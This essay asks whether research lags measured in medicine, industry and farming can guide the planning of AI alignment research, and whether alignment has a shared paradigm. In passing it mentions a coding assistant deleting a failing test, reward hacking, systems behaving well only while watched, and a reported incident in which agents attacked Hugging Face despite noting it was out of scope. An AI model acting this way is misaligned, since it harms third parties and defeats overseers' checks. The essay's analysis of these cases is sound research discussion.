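# Do research lags from mature sciences apply to AI alignment?

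## What is a research lag, and why apply one to alignment?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. For example, a coding assistant asked to make a failing test pass might delete the test, which satisfies the wording of the request but doesn't give the programmer the working program they wanted. Some alignment research addresses faults like this in systems already on sale, and companies can use the results quickly. Other work is much further from use. Researchers in agent foundations, for instance, look for a mathematical account of what an agent is and how it makes decisions, and engineers may not be able to use the answer for decades.

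A research lag is the time from a piece of research to a stated kind of practical use. Its length depends on which events are chosen as the start and finish, so a lag is of little use as a number unless both are stated. Alexander Fleming reported penicillin in 1929, and doctors in Oxford injected a patient with the purified drug in 1941, twelve years later. Counting to mass production in 1944 instead gives a lag of fifteen years.

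Researchers have measured lags in medicine, farming and industry. Alignment is too young to have many of its own, so one option is to borrow lags from these older fields. They would then serve as a reference class, the set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate a new one. For example, a city that wants to know how long its metro line will take might look at the last thirty lines that other cities built. This works well when the new case resembles the old ones. If the new line has to pass under a river and none of the thirty did, their average may be badly wrong, and the city couldn't tell that from the average alone.

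Alignment may differ from the measured fields by lacking a paradigm, the term the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for the achievements, problems, methods and standards that a field's researchers share. Researchers who have a paradigm can take the basics for granted and build on each other's results. Without one, they tend to split into schools and argue about foundations. People who write about alignment call a field without a paradigm preparadigmatic. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from a group that works on agent foundations, applies the word to that specialty and to alignment generally. Dovetail's reason is that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though it adds that they do broadly agree on a cluster of problems in need of a paradigm.

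Under Kuhn's idea, the wait for useful research has two parts. Formation time is the time a field takes to reach its first shared framework. In the study of electricity, by Kuhn's account, it lasted until Benjamin Franklin's work in the mid-eighteenth century. Translation lag is the time from an accepted result to its practical use. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and Guglielmo Marconi's company was sending paid messages with them about ten years later. An established field faces only the translation lag, but a young field may face both, unless it can produce useful results before it has a shared framework.

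### The argument from lags to priorities

Written out, the argument that borrows these lags has four steps.

1. In the fields where people have measured it, useful research often took decades to pay off.
2. Alignment is research, so its results will take about as long.
3. Very capable AI may arrive sooner than that.
4. Slow alignment agendas will therefore not pay off in time, and people and money should go to work with quicker uses.

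Step 2 applies the lag from other fields to alignment. Its first half is true but gives little reason to expect a similar lag, since testing house paint and number theory are both research and nobody expects them to share a timetable. The second half follows only if alignment belongs in the same reference class as medicine, farming and industry, which is an assumption about how the field works and needs its own evidence.

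Step 4 is also less simple than it seems, because an agenda that cannot produce results in time through human effort might still be worth starting. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) grants that short timelines seem to leave no time for some lines of alignment research, but argues that future AI systems could take up the unfinished work. On this view, people could use a half-built theory to direct the AI's work, and would have a better idea of what to ask for. Nesov thinks this matters most for agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model, and AI control, which tries to keep untrusted models from doing damage, have plausible uses sooner.

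One reader of the post guessed that short timelines still make such research ten times less useful, because deep theory takes time away from work on the systems companies are about to release, and because a mistaken theory could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another pointed out that somebody has to assign the work, and that AI companies' automated researchers are unlikely to pursue an agenda that company leaders do not respect. A third answered that outsiders could assign it themselves using publicly available models, but this holds only as long as companies keep selling access to their best systems. None of these points affects step 2. Nesov's reply has AI researchers finish the work, so it replaces the lag for human researchers with one that nobody has measured.

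The step from timing to priorities is broadly sound. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Strategies that take a long time to produce results are most valuable in the later worlds, while detailed plans built on techniques that are ready now are most valuable in the earliest. For reducing the risk that AI systems seize power, Forethought suggests that experienced people who can start immediately should concentrate on the shorter timelines, while funders should look closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry. It also warns that some work for the later worlds has to begin now. Forethought published these tentative judgements as a rough research note.

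### When might very capable AI arrive?

Step 3 needs a date, which is meaningful only if the event is specified. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a December 2024 survey of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

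The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has one of the earliest current forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive, more likely than not, during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

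Even the people who hold these dates adopted them recently. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for a lesser milestone, the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The group's August update changed its forecasts only slightly.

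METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

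A forecast that moves this far because of one report is only as reliable as that report, and outsiders cannot check much of it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers contrary evidence from other companies, arguing that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. He writes that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict.

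A panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly is at the late end of the range. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can do the work of every mainly non-physical occupation to a high standard. In each occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments,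 gave 2047.

It is easy to overlook the condition that the event happens at all. If the event has an 80% chance of ever happening, and an even chance of happening by 2050 if it does, the overall chance that it happens by 2050 is roughly 40%.

The two groups are partly forecasting different things. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at one occupation, while the institute's AGI has to be good at nearly all desk work, affordable and on the market. But Lifland and colleagues think an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks may arrive before 2028, and that AI would have to be more capable than the institute's AGI. So most of the gap seems to reflect disagreement about the speed of progress.

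The experts' date is probably too late. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and its short-range forecasts already looked too slow while the survey was open. Forecasting Research Institute had asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. This doesn't show that 2027 is right, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviews five kinds of expert forecast, describes none of them as especially reliable.

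### Three lags against two dates

The studies of industry, medicine and farming found lags of 7, 17 and 24 years, each measured between a different pair of events. The table adds each lag to 2026 and compares the resulting dates with the two forecasts.

| Research lag | Research begun in 2026 is useful in | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | AGI in 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, median expert) |
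|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 2033 | 6 years late | 17 years to spare |
| 17 years | 2043 | 16 years late | 7 years to spare |
| 24 years | 2050 | 23 years late | no margin |

If the early forecast is right, the choice of lag hardly matters, because new research would come too late under all three. To help before the deadline, new research would have to be useful within about a year. Older research could still help in time because part of its lag has already passed. Work from 2020 with a seven-year lag, for example, would become useful in 2027.

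Going by the median of the late forecast, new research mostly arrives in time. But the experts put a quarter of their probability at 2039 or earlier, so by their estimates, research with a 17-year lag has a more than one in four chance of arriving too late. Research with a seven-year lag would very likely be ready in time.

The lag borrowed from other sciences matters most for intermediate arrival dates. If very capable AI arrives in 2035, the middle case that Forethought considers, an agenda begun in 2026 would be ready two years early with a 7-year lag and eight years late with a 17-year lag. Few people are certain enough of any arrival date to ignore the intermediate ones. Even Lifland and colleagues leave a substantial chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will not exist by the start of 2028. Anyone planning for several possible dates has to assume some lag, and an error of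 ten years could lead a funder to drop an agenda that would have been ready in time or keep funding one that will not be.

There are two reasons to doubt that alignment will follow the timetable of the fields that supplied these numbers. First, alignment lacks a shared framework. If its researchers do not yet agree on what counts as a result, they may need an unknown amount of time to reach that agreement before a lag that starts from an accepted result can begin. The borrowed lags would then tend to be too short. Second, the field is growing rapidly, which would tend to make the borrowed lags too long. A field that keeps adding people and money may get through some of its work faster than older fields did, at least where researchers can divide the work.

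## What do the measured lags of mature sciences count?

The 7-year lag from industry starts with a university finding and ends with the first sale of a product that depended on it. The 24-year lag from agriculture starts when a government spends money on farm research and ends when that spending has its largest effect on farm productivity. The 17-year lag from medicine has no single meaning, because several researchers arrived at the number by measuring different intervals.

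### Medicine's 17 years

Health policy writers often repeat that research takes 17 years on average to reach patients. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* links the figure's popularity to a 2011 review by Morris, Wooding and Grant titled "The answer is 17 years, what is the question?" They collected 23 papers quantifying delays in health research and found few that they could compare. One paper measured the time between registering a trial and publishing it, another the time from a drug's first clinical tests to its approval, and a third how long new statistical techniques took to gather citations. Only one of the 23 followed research into medical practice.

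Three of the estimates came to 17 years by different methods. Balas and Boren added up the lengths of the stages between original research and routine care, which they took from separate studies. One stage had a published range of 6 to 13 years, which makes their total 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues started with five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced citations back through four generations of papers, which spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for the other three. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. The reviewers wondered whether the agreement was a coincidence, and suggested that researchers may not find longer lags because they can't trace older papers.

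Medicine also has a 24-year figure, unrelated to the one from farming. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2008. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), they started with treatments featured in papers from 1990 to 2004 that had more than 1,000 citations, then searched backwards for the first publication to describe each treatment. The median time from that first description to the highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took 14 to 44 years.

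*Turning Science into Therapies* (2009), a blog post, gives 24 years as the average time to an accepted therapy, with a span of 14 to 44. But the underlying study counted the years to a much-cited paper, which can appear before or after doctors accept a treatment. The span also leaves out the quarter of treatments that took longer than 44 years. When the researchers counted only to the first use in humans, the middle half of treatments took 0 to 28 years.

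*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney et al., 2015) used more consistent start and end points in seven British case studies of cardiovascular disease and mental health. It measured from when someone defined a particular intervention and selected it for testing, which for a drug is usually when chemists first made it, to the start of a concerted national roll-out in the UK. The drug olanzapine took 20 years, the drug amlodipine took 23, and screening for swollen abdominal arteries took 26. Cognitive behavioural therapy took 49 years for depression and 48 for schizophrenia.

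The lag for smoking had no obvious end point. Hanney and colleagues counted 26 years from the first evidence that smoking causes illness to a ban on television advertising, and 54 years to a widespread advertising ban. They counted 39 years from the evidence on passive smoking to widespread bans. The starting point could be just as hard to define. Olanzapine's lag was 20 years, or 28 if the count begins with the early research that preceded the drug.

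Their breakdown of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, dates the stages. Large trials began six years after discovery. Another ten years passed before the first research review, and seven more before the first policy statement. So about three-quarters of the lag came after the drug had reached its final stage of testing. Some of that time went into gathering evidence that the drug was safe and worth paying for. Patients can also benefit before the measured lag ends, since doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before any guideline recommends it.

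### From universities to products and farms

The 7-year figure comes from *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991). The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries. He asked their research executives which products and processes introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have arrived at least a year later without recent academic research. About 11% of new products and 9% of new processes met this condition, and they were first introduced commercially an average of about seven years after the academic finding.

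If a product needed several findings, Mansfield measured the lag from the last one, which can shorten it drastically. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. If the genome was the last finding the vaccine needed, the lag was eleven months. But the vaccine also relied on work published in 2005 by Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who showed how to make synthetic messenger RNA less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Measured from 2005, the lag was fifteen years.

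The lag Mansfield measured also leaves out the time it takes to make the finding. Research begun in 2026 would be useful in 2033 only if it produced its result immediately. A project that needs five years to find anything would not be useful until 2038, even with Mansfield's short lag.

The lag varied even within industry, and tended to be longer in larger firms. Mansfield later repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. AcaWiki's summary of that update, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, reports a significantly shorter lag in the later period.

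In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), James Adams built indicators of accumulated academic science and compared them with the productivity of manufacturing industries. He found a lag of roughly 20 years between research appearing in universities and its effect on the productivity of an industry that absorbed it, much longer than Mansfield's figure. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 for science that reached an industry indirectly, through other industries. Adams and Mansfield can both be right, because Mansfield measured the time until one firm first sold a product, whereas an industry's productivity rises only after enough firms have put the knowledge to use.

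Farm economists measure the lag in a similar way but start from spending. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, report a model of public research spending and farm productivity in 48 US states. The model treats useful knowledge in year *t* as a weighted sum of past spending:

K(t) = b₀R(t) + b₁R(t−1) + b₂R(t−2) + … + b₅₀R(t−50)

R is research spending in one year, and each weight b is how much a dollar spent a given number of years ago counts today. The weights were chosen to best explain changes in productivity. In the preferred version, they start low, peak at 24 years and then fade, with most of the effect over after 35 years. Farm research begun in 2026 would therefore have its largest effect in 2050, but would be useful years earlier.

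The peak also depends on the form of the equation. It came in year 24 when the researchers related the logarithm of productivity to the logarithm of knowledge, but in year 13 when they used the plain values with the same farm records. They reasonably preferred the logarithmic version because it performed better statistically and agreed better with what they already believed about research.

Economists who study industrial research often assume instead that research has its greatest effect immediately and that the effect then shrinks by about 15% a year. On that assumption, 44% of the effect is left after five years and 20% after ten. Such a model cannot reveal a delay before research becomes useful, because its starting assumption rules one out. Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Slow Magic* that many economists get the timing wrong. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston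 and Pardey (2025) tested the competing models on long-run American farm data. They rejected the models common in studies of industry and again preferred a lag spread over 50 years.

The history of individual crops makes a long lag plausible. In 1918 Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, proposed a practical way to produce hybrid corn. Hybrid seed began spreading in Iowa in the early 1930s, after breeders had adapted it to local conditions. According to Alston and colleagues, the relevant research began at least 20 years before commercial planting became significant, and 40 years before adoption levelled off.

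In wheat breeding, it can be hard to choose when a lag starts. The variety Pioneer 2375 went on sale in 1989, but 31 of the 133 documented entries in its pedigree date from before 1920. Breeders needed perhaps five to ten years to develop a variety like this, but they were working with material that earlier breeders had spent most of a century improving.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Sample | Result |
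|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011 | Varies by paper | Varies by paper | 23 papers on delays in health research | Few comparable; three different routes to 17 years |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2008 | First publication describing a treatment | Highly cited paper on the treatment | Treatments in papers from 1990–2004 with over 1,000 citations | Median 24 years; middle half 14–44 |
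| Hanney and colleagues | Somebody defines an intervention and selects it for testing | National roll-out begins in the UK | Seven case studies in cardiovascular disease and mental health | 18–54 years |
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed | First commercial introduction | Products and processes of 76 US firms, 1975–85 | Mean of about 7 years |
| Adams | Research appears in universities | Effect on an industry's productivity | Manufacturing industries | About 20 years; 10 for academic technology, 30 for science arriving through other industries |
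| Alston and colleagues | Public money spent on research | Effect on farm productivity | 48 US states; spending 1890–2002, productivity 1949–2002 | Largest effect at 24 years; some effect for up to 50 |

### Hindsight and TRACES

How far back a researcher looks can change both the length of the lag and the apparent value of basic research. Two American studies in the 1960s tried to identify the research that had made modern technology possible, and they reached opposite conclusions. Mansfield notes in his study that Project Hindsight covered about 20 weapons systems and TRACES covered five major innovations.

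The Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight to learn what it had gained from its research budget. Teams of scientists and engineers examined systems that included missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft, and identified about 700 research "events" that had made these systems better than their predecessors. They classed about 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all of the science had a practical aim, and undirected basic research accounted for about 0.3% of all events. The teams mostly looked back about 20 years, to the end of the Second World War.

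The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned the 1968 report Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES). TRACES followed the histories of five innovations back 50 years or more: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemical technique that traps reactive molecules in a frozen gas. It identified about 340 key events in total. Roughly 70% were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge, without the eventual product in mind. This research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

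A 20-year window would miss that peak. Suppose an invention depended on ten pieces of research. Four were basic studies done 45, 35, 28 and 24 years before it, and six were engineering projects done in the 20 years before it. A correct count over the 50 years before the invention would show that 40% of the research was basic and that the longest lag was 45 years. An equally correct count over 20 years would show no basic research and no lag longer than 20 years.

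The difference in windows probably explains only part of the difference in results. A new missile improves on an older one, so much of its history is engineering, while the electron microscope came out of new physics. Each sponsor also had a stake in the answer it got. But even if the two teams had studied the same inventions, such different windows would have made their results differ.

Mansfield used an even shorter window, counting only academic research done within 15 years of the product's introduction, so no lag in his sample could be longer than that. He acknowledged that some people in the drug industry thought 15 years too short, but he cited an earlier study by Gellman, which had no such limit and found an average of 7.2 years for innovations introduced between 1953 and 1973. That makes it less likely that the cut-off alone produced the short lag. However, Gellman looked at inventions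 conceived at universities, and an invention is closer to a product than a scientific finding.

### Selection on success

The studies that trace individual products or treatments are also limited because they start from things that worked. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues began with famous treatments, Mansfield with products on sale and Project Hindsight with weapons the military had built. A finding that was never put to use has no end date, so the average excludes it. Because of this selection on success, the resulting lag measures how long successful research took, whereas a funder usually wants to know how likely new research is to be useful by a certain date.

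To answer the funder's question, a researcher has to pick findings before knowing how they turned out and follow them forward. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They searched six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. Then they checked what had become of those claims by October 2002, around 20 years later.

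- 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial.
- 19 had led to at least one trial with a favourable result.
- 5 had a licence for clinical use.
- 1 was in extensive use, a count that *Turning Science into Therapies* quotes from the team's later paper.

After about two decades, roughly 5% of these promising findings had produced a licensed treatment and 1% a widely used one. A median time to licensing can't be calculated for the whole group, because 96 of the 101 findings had not produced a licensed treatment. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis called the rate at which major promises of basic science reach the clinic "inefficient and disappointing".

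The calculation that connects the two kinds of study is short:

chance of use by year *t* = *p* × F(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that a finding is ever used, and F(*t*) is the share of eventual successes that have arrived by year *t*. A lag computed from successes describes only F. For instance, a median lag of 24 years means F(24) is one half. With that same lag, the chance that a finding is used by year 24 would be 5% if one finding in ten is ever used, and 45% if nine in ten are.

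A second error arises when some findings that will prove useful have not yet done so. Suppose 100 findings are published in the same year and ten eventually become useful, after 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 26, 30, 45 and 60 years. Their median lag is 20 years. A historian who counts the successes in year 20 sees only the first five and reports a median of 12. A funder who reads that figure might expect a new finding to be in use after 12 years, but only three of the hundred were.

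Ranking projects by their lags can therefore lead to bad choices. Suppose one agenda has a 5% chance of ever working and, if it works, a median lag of 5 years. A second has a 40% chance and a median lag of 17 years. By year 17 the second has a 20% chance of having worked, and the first has at most 5%. The first is the better choice only if the deadline is so close that the second, even if it eventually works, would almost certainly miss it. Adding a lag to 2026 likewise gives the date when research would be useful if it succeeded, but not how likely it is to succeed.

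In the 2003 study, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also found that technologies without a published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to be tested on people later. Work on many old findings had stalled, so even with a typical lag of 24 years, a 12-year-old finding is not necessarily halfway to use. Technologies moved into clinical testing about eight times faster when an author of the original article worked in industry, with a wide plausible range of three to nineteen times. Companies may have sped up the work or joined the projects that already looked best.

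The 5% figure covers only articles whose authors advertised a medical use, and authors can be too optimistic. It also includes only direct clinical use, so a failed treatment that taught later researchers something doesn't count as a success. The success rate in another field could be much higher or lower. Researchers would have to measure it separately, since they can't derive it from the lags of successful cases.

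Adams's study and the one by Alston and colleagues avoid part of this problem. The farm model used by Alston and colleagues includes all public research spending, even money that went to failed projects. Adams measured the whole stock of academic science, not just the discoveries that industry used. But both results are averages over enormous numbers of projects. They estimate when a whole field's research tends to produce benefits, and a funder can't use them to work out the chance that one agenda will be useful by 2035.

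### A starting result and an agreed end point

To measure a research lag, somebody has to identify the result that starts it and the event that would end it. This is unusually easy for drugs because companies and regulators leave dated records of when a compound was made, patented and licensed. Hanney and colleagues even found dates for their two drugs in patent court cases.

The team had more trouble with psychological treatments and health services. These often had many small trials spread over years instead of one decisive trial, so the team could not divide the lag into the usual stages. In one case, early intervention for schizophrenia, a policy statement appeared before the first research review. The team had started with a list of nearly 200 events and cut it to 11, partly because dating them all would have taken too much work. If medical researchers with good records have to make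 this many choices, two of them can easily report different lags for the same treatment.

Estimating an average lag for a whole field doesn't require tracing a particular discovery, but it does require an agreed measure of what the field's research produces. Alston and colleagues used spending records going back to 1890 and a measure of farm productivity that combined 74 kinds of output and 58 kinds of input. They could do that because economists broadly agree on what farms produce and how to value it. Alignment researchers may disagree about what counts as a result, in which case they would also disagree about when a lag starts and ends.

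## In what sense does alignment lack a shared framework?

In Kuhn's account, a paradigm begins with a piece of research so successful that other researchers model their own work on it. *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, gives two requirements. The research has to be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and it has to leave them plenty of problems to work on. Newton's *Opticks* did both for the study of light.

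Before Newton, several schools disagreed about what light was. One took it to be particles coming off objects, while another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye. Each school concentrated on the observations its own theory explained best. Writers had no standard methods and no standard set of phenomena that everybody had to explain, and they spent much of each book arguing with other schools. Kuhn still counts them as scientists, and credits every school with ideas and techniques that Newton later used.

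*Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a later chapter, compares research under a paradigm to doing a jigsaw. A jigsaw has a solution, and there are rules about what counts as one, such as using all the pieces and placing them plain side down. Researchers with a paradigm similarly know which problems are worth attempting, which methods they can use and what a solution must look like. A field might agree on one of these without agreeing on the others, so it makes sense to check separately whether alignment researchers agree on each.

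Journals, conferences and job titles are weaker evidence of a shared framework. Kuhn associates them with a first paradigm in the natural sciences but makes an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need outside the field. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes AI safety as a recognised discipline with substantial teams at the major developers. That is true, but a company that sells AI systems has reason to hire a safety team whether or not the team's members share a framework.

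### The dispute over the label

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, discusses the field's "preparadigmicity" in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide for newcomers. He says the field has no shared frames, meaning ways of setting up its problems, so new researchers have to choose an agenda without a template and then work hard to explain it to everyone else. He considers this discussion a necessary step towards a paradigm. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* goes further, telling readers who wonder what alignment research is like that there is no such thing. It adds that most people in the field aren't doing real alignment research, a remark one would expect in a field that has split into schools.

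Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers produce knowledge, suggests a practical test of whether a reader can tell where new work fits in a field. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute, a trained reader can open a paper and see what kind of result it contains and how it relates to the rest of the field, and the author's name hardly matters. When Shimi read a new post about alignment, his best guess at where it belonged came from the author and a few keywords.

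Shimi nevertheless warns against adopting a single framework too early. Everyone might study a basic concept such as agency, for example, hoping that fully understanding it would make alignment easy. But a field's first paradigm usually can't handle the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and he thinks working through several paradigms takes decades at best. If the field instead settled now what "AI" and "well-behaved" mean and had everyone solve the resulting problem, researchers might make steady progress on the wrong problem. He would rather let several sets of assumptions compete, with authors stating which ones they use. One reader replied that nobody seemed to be proposing such a rush, and Shimi said he had met the idea only in private conversations.

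Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks advice like Wentworth's misreads Kuhn. In his reading, a field reaches a paradigm when one approach wins by solving problems that its rivals already consider important, not when members explain their frames to one another until they all settle on an average. Kwa therefore thinks researchers should talk to people in other camps mainly to learn which problems those people consider important, and then use their own approach to try to solve them.

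Kuhn's history supports Kwa's view. Franklin won over other students of electricity largely by explaining the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Explanation is still useful, since rivals can't be impressed by a result they don't understand, and Kwa accepts that researchers must develop a frame before they can solve anything with it. But if he is right, discussion alone won't produce a paradigm without an impressive result. Alignment doesn't seem to have one that every camp accepts. In a forum conversation about the field's progress, one participant could name only two results they counted as progress, and expected other researchers to disagree about what counts.

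One critic on an alignment forum objects to using Kuhn at all. The critic points out that physicists without a shared framework can disagree even about what counts as an explanation. AI safety researchers are trying to build a particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. The critic thinks they mostly agree on that goal but are confused about how to reach it, so the Apollo programme would be a better comparison than early physics. The critic also notes that Kuhn's scheme has little systematic evidence beyond his own case studies.

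The comparison with Apollo works only if people can tell when they have succeeded. NASA had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back alive, and anyone could see whether it had. There is no comparable test for "a superintelligence that is good for humanity". Two people who both want one may have quite different outcomes in mind, so they could disagree about every attempt to achieve it.

### Problems and methods

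Alignment researchers do share a list of problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five: harmful side effects, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure), supervising AI at scale, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. These problems shaped much of the later technical work, according to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025).

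Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but people in the field often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Roytburg and Miller looked for the same division in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords to sort researchers into AI safety and AI ethics, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Broadly, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

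This shows a divided community, but it is weaker evidence that alignment researchers disagree with each other. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher may never write a paper together because they study different things. The separation is also incomplete, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used both vocabularies.

Researchers disagree more deeply about whether the central problem has a solution. Kuhn writes that researchers working under a paradigm choose problems they can assume are solvable, and that an urgent problem such as curing cancer may not qualify. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment in general does not qualify. Developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but Großmann thinks they can't guarantee good behaviour across everything a general-purpose system may encounter.

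For the mathematical part of the argument, Großmann cites a proof about deciding whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. The problem is NP-hard for simple neural networks, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. It is undecidable for systems that can run any program, so no procedure can always give the right answer. Both are worst-case results, so a particular property of a particular system may still be easy to check. They count against a universal test for alignment and give researchers a reason to work on smaller problems.

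Alignment researchers differ more in their methods than in the problems they study. Some run experiments on current models, some prove theorems about idealised agents, and others rely on general arguments about what a very capable system would do. Physicists whose theories predict different readings can build an instrument to test them, but the largest disagreements in alignment are about systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have to decide how far the evidence from current models carries over. Optimists think a technique that works today will probably work on the next generation, while pessimists think its success today is almost no evidence of that, because a system cleverer than its overseers might behave well only while they were watching. Both can therefore keep their views after reading about the same successful experiment.

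More capable models are making some of these arguments testable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and, as Großmann recounts, classed the attack as a misalignment incident. Agents had noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside the intended scope of the task, but carried on. Researchers who used to argue about whether an AI would knowingly exceed its instructions now have a documented case to study, but they can't infer from it how often a more capable system would do so, or whether a given training method would stop it.

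### What counts as success?

"Misaligned" has at least two meanings in current use, and Großmann shows that they can lead to opposite verdicts. A system may be called misaligned because it departs from a target set beforehand, such as a user's instructions, or because its behaviour led to harm, whatever anyone had asked for. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would probably count as aligned in the first sense, given what people wanted and knew at the time. In the second sense, the verdict would depend on how transformers eventually affected the world, and could change from one decade to the next.

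People also disagree about whether alignment can be finished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, wants AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem. Großmann regards AI safety as a continuing task that changes with the society around the systems, and so would never expect to record a completion date. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a class of problems rather than a single challenge. These problems arise whenever one agent acts for another with different goals and information.

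Many papers leave the target of alignment vague. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values. The papers relied heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person liked better. The sample probably exaggerates this reliance, because the team collected papers that cited four influential works, most of them about training models on human feedback. But the 94 papers are among the most cited in the field, so the missing definitions aren't confined to obscure work.

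Even researchers who share a target need to agree on what evidence would show that a system meets it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains why this is harder in alignment than in the rest of AI. Most AI research shows that a system can do something, so one good demonstration is strong evidence, but alignment research has to show that a system won't do something, even in situations nobody has tried. Aircraft engineers face a similar task and aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Alignment researchers lack the long accident records and well-understood failure modes that aircraft engineers can rely on.

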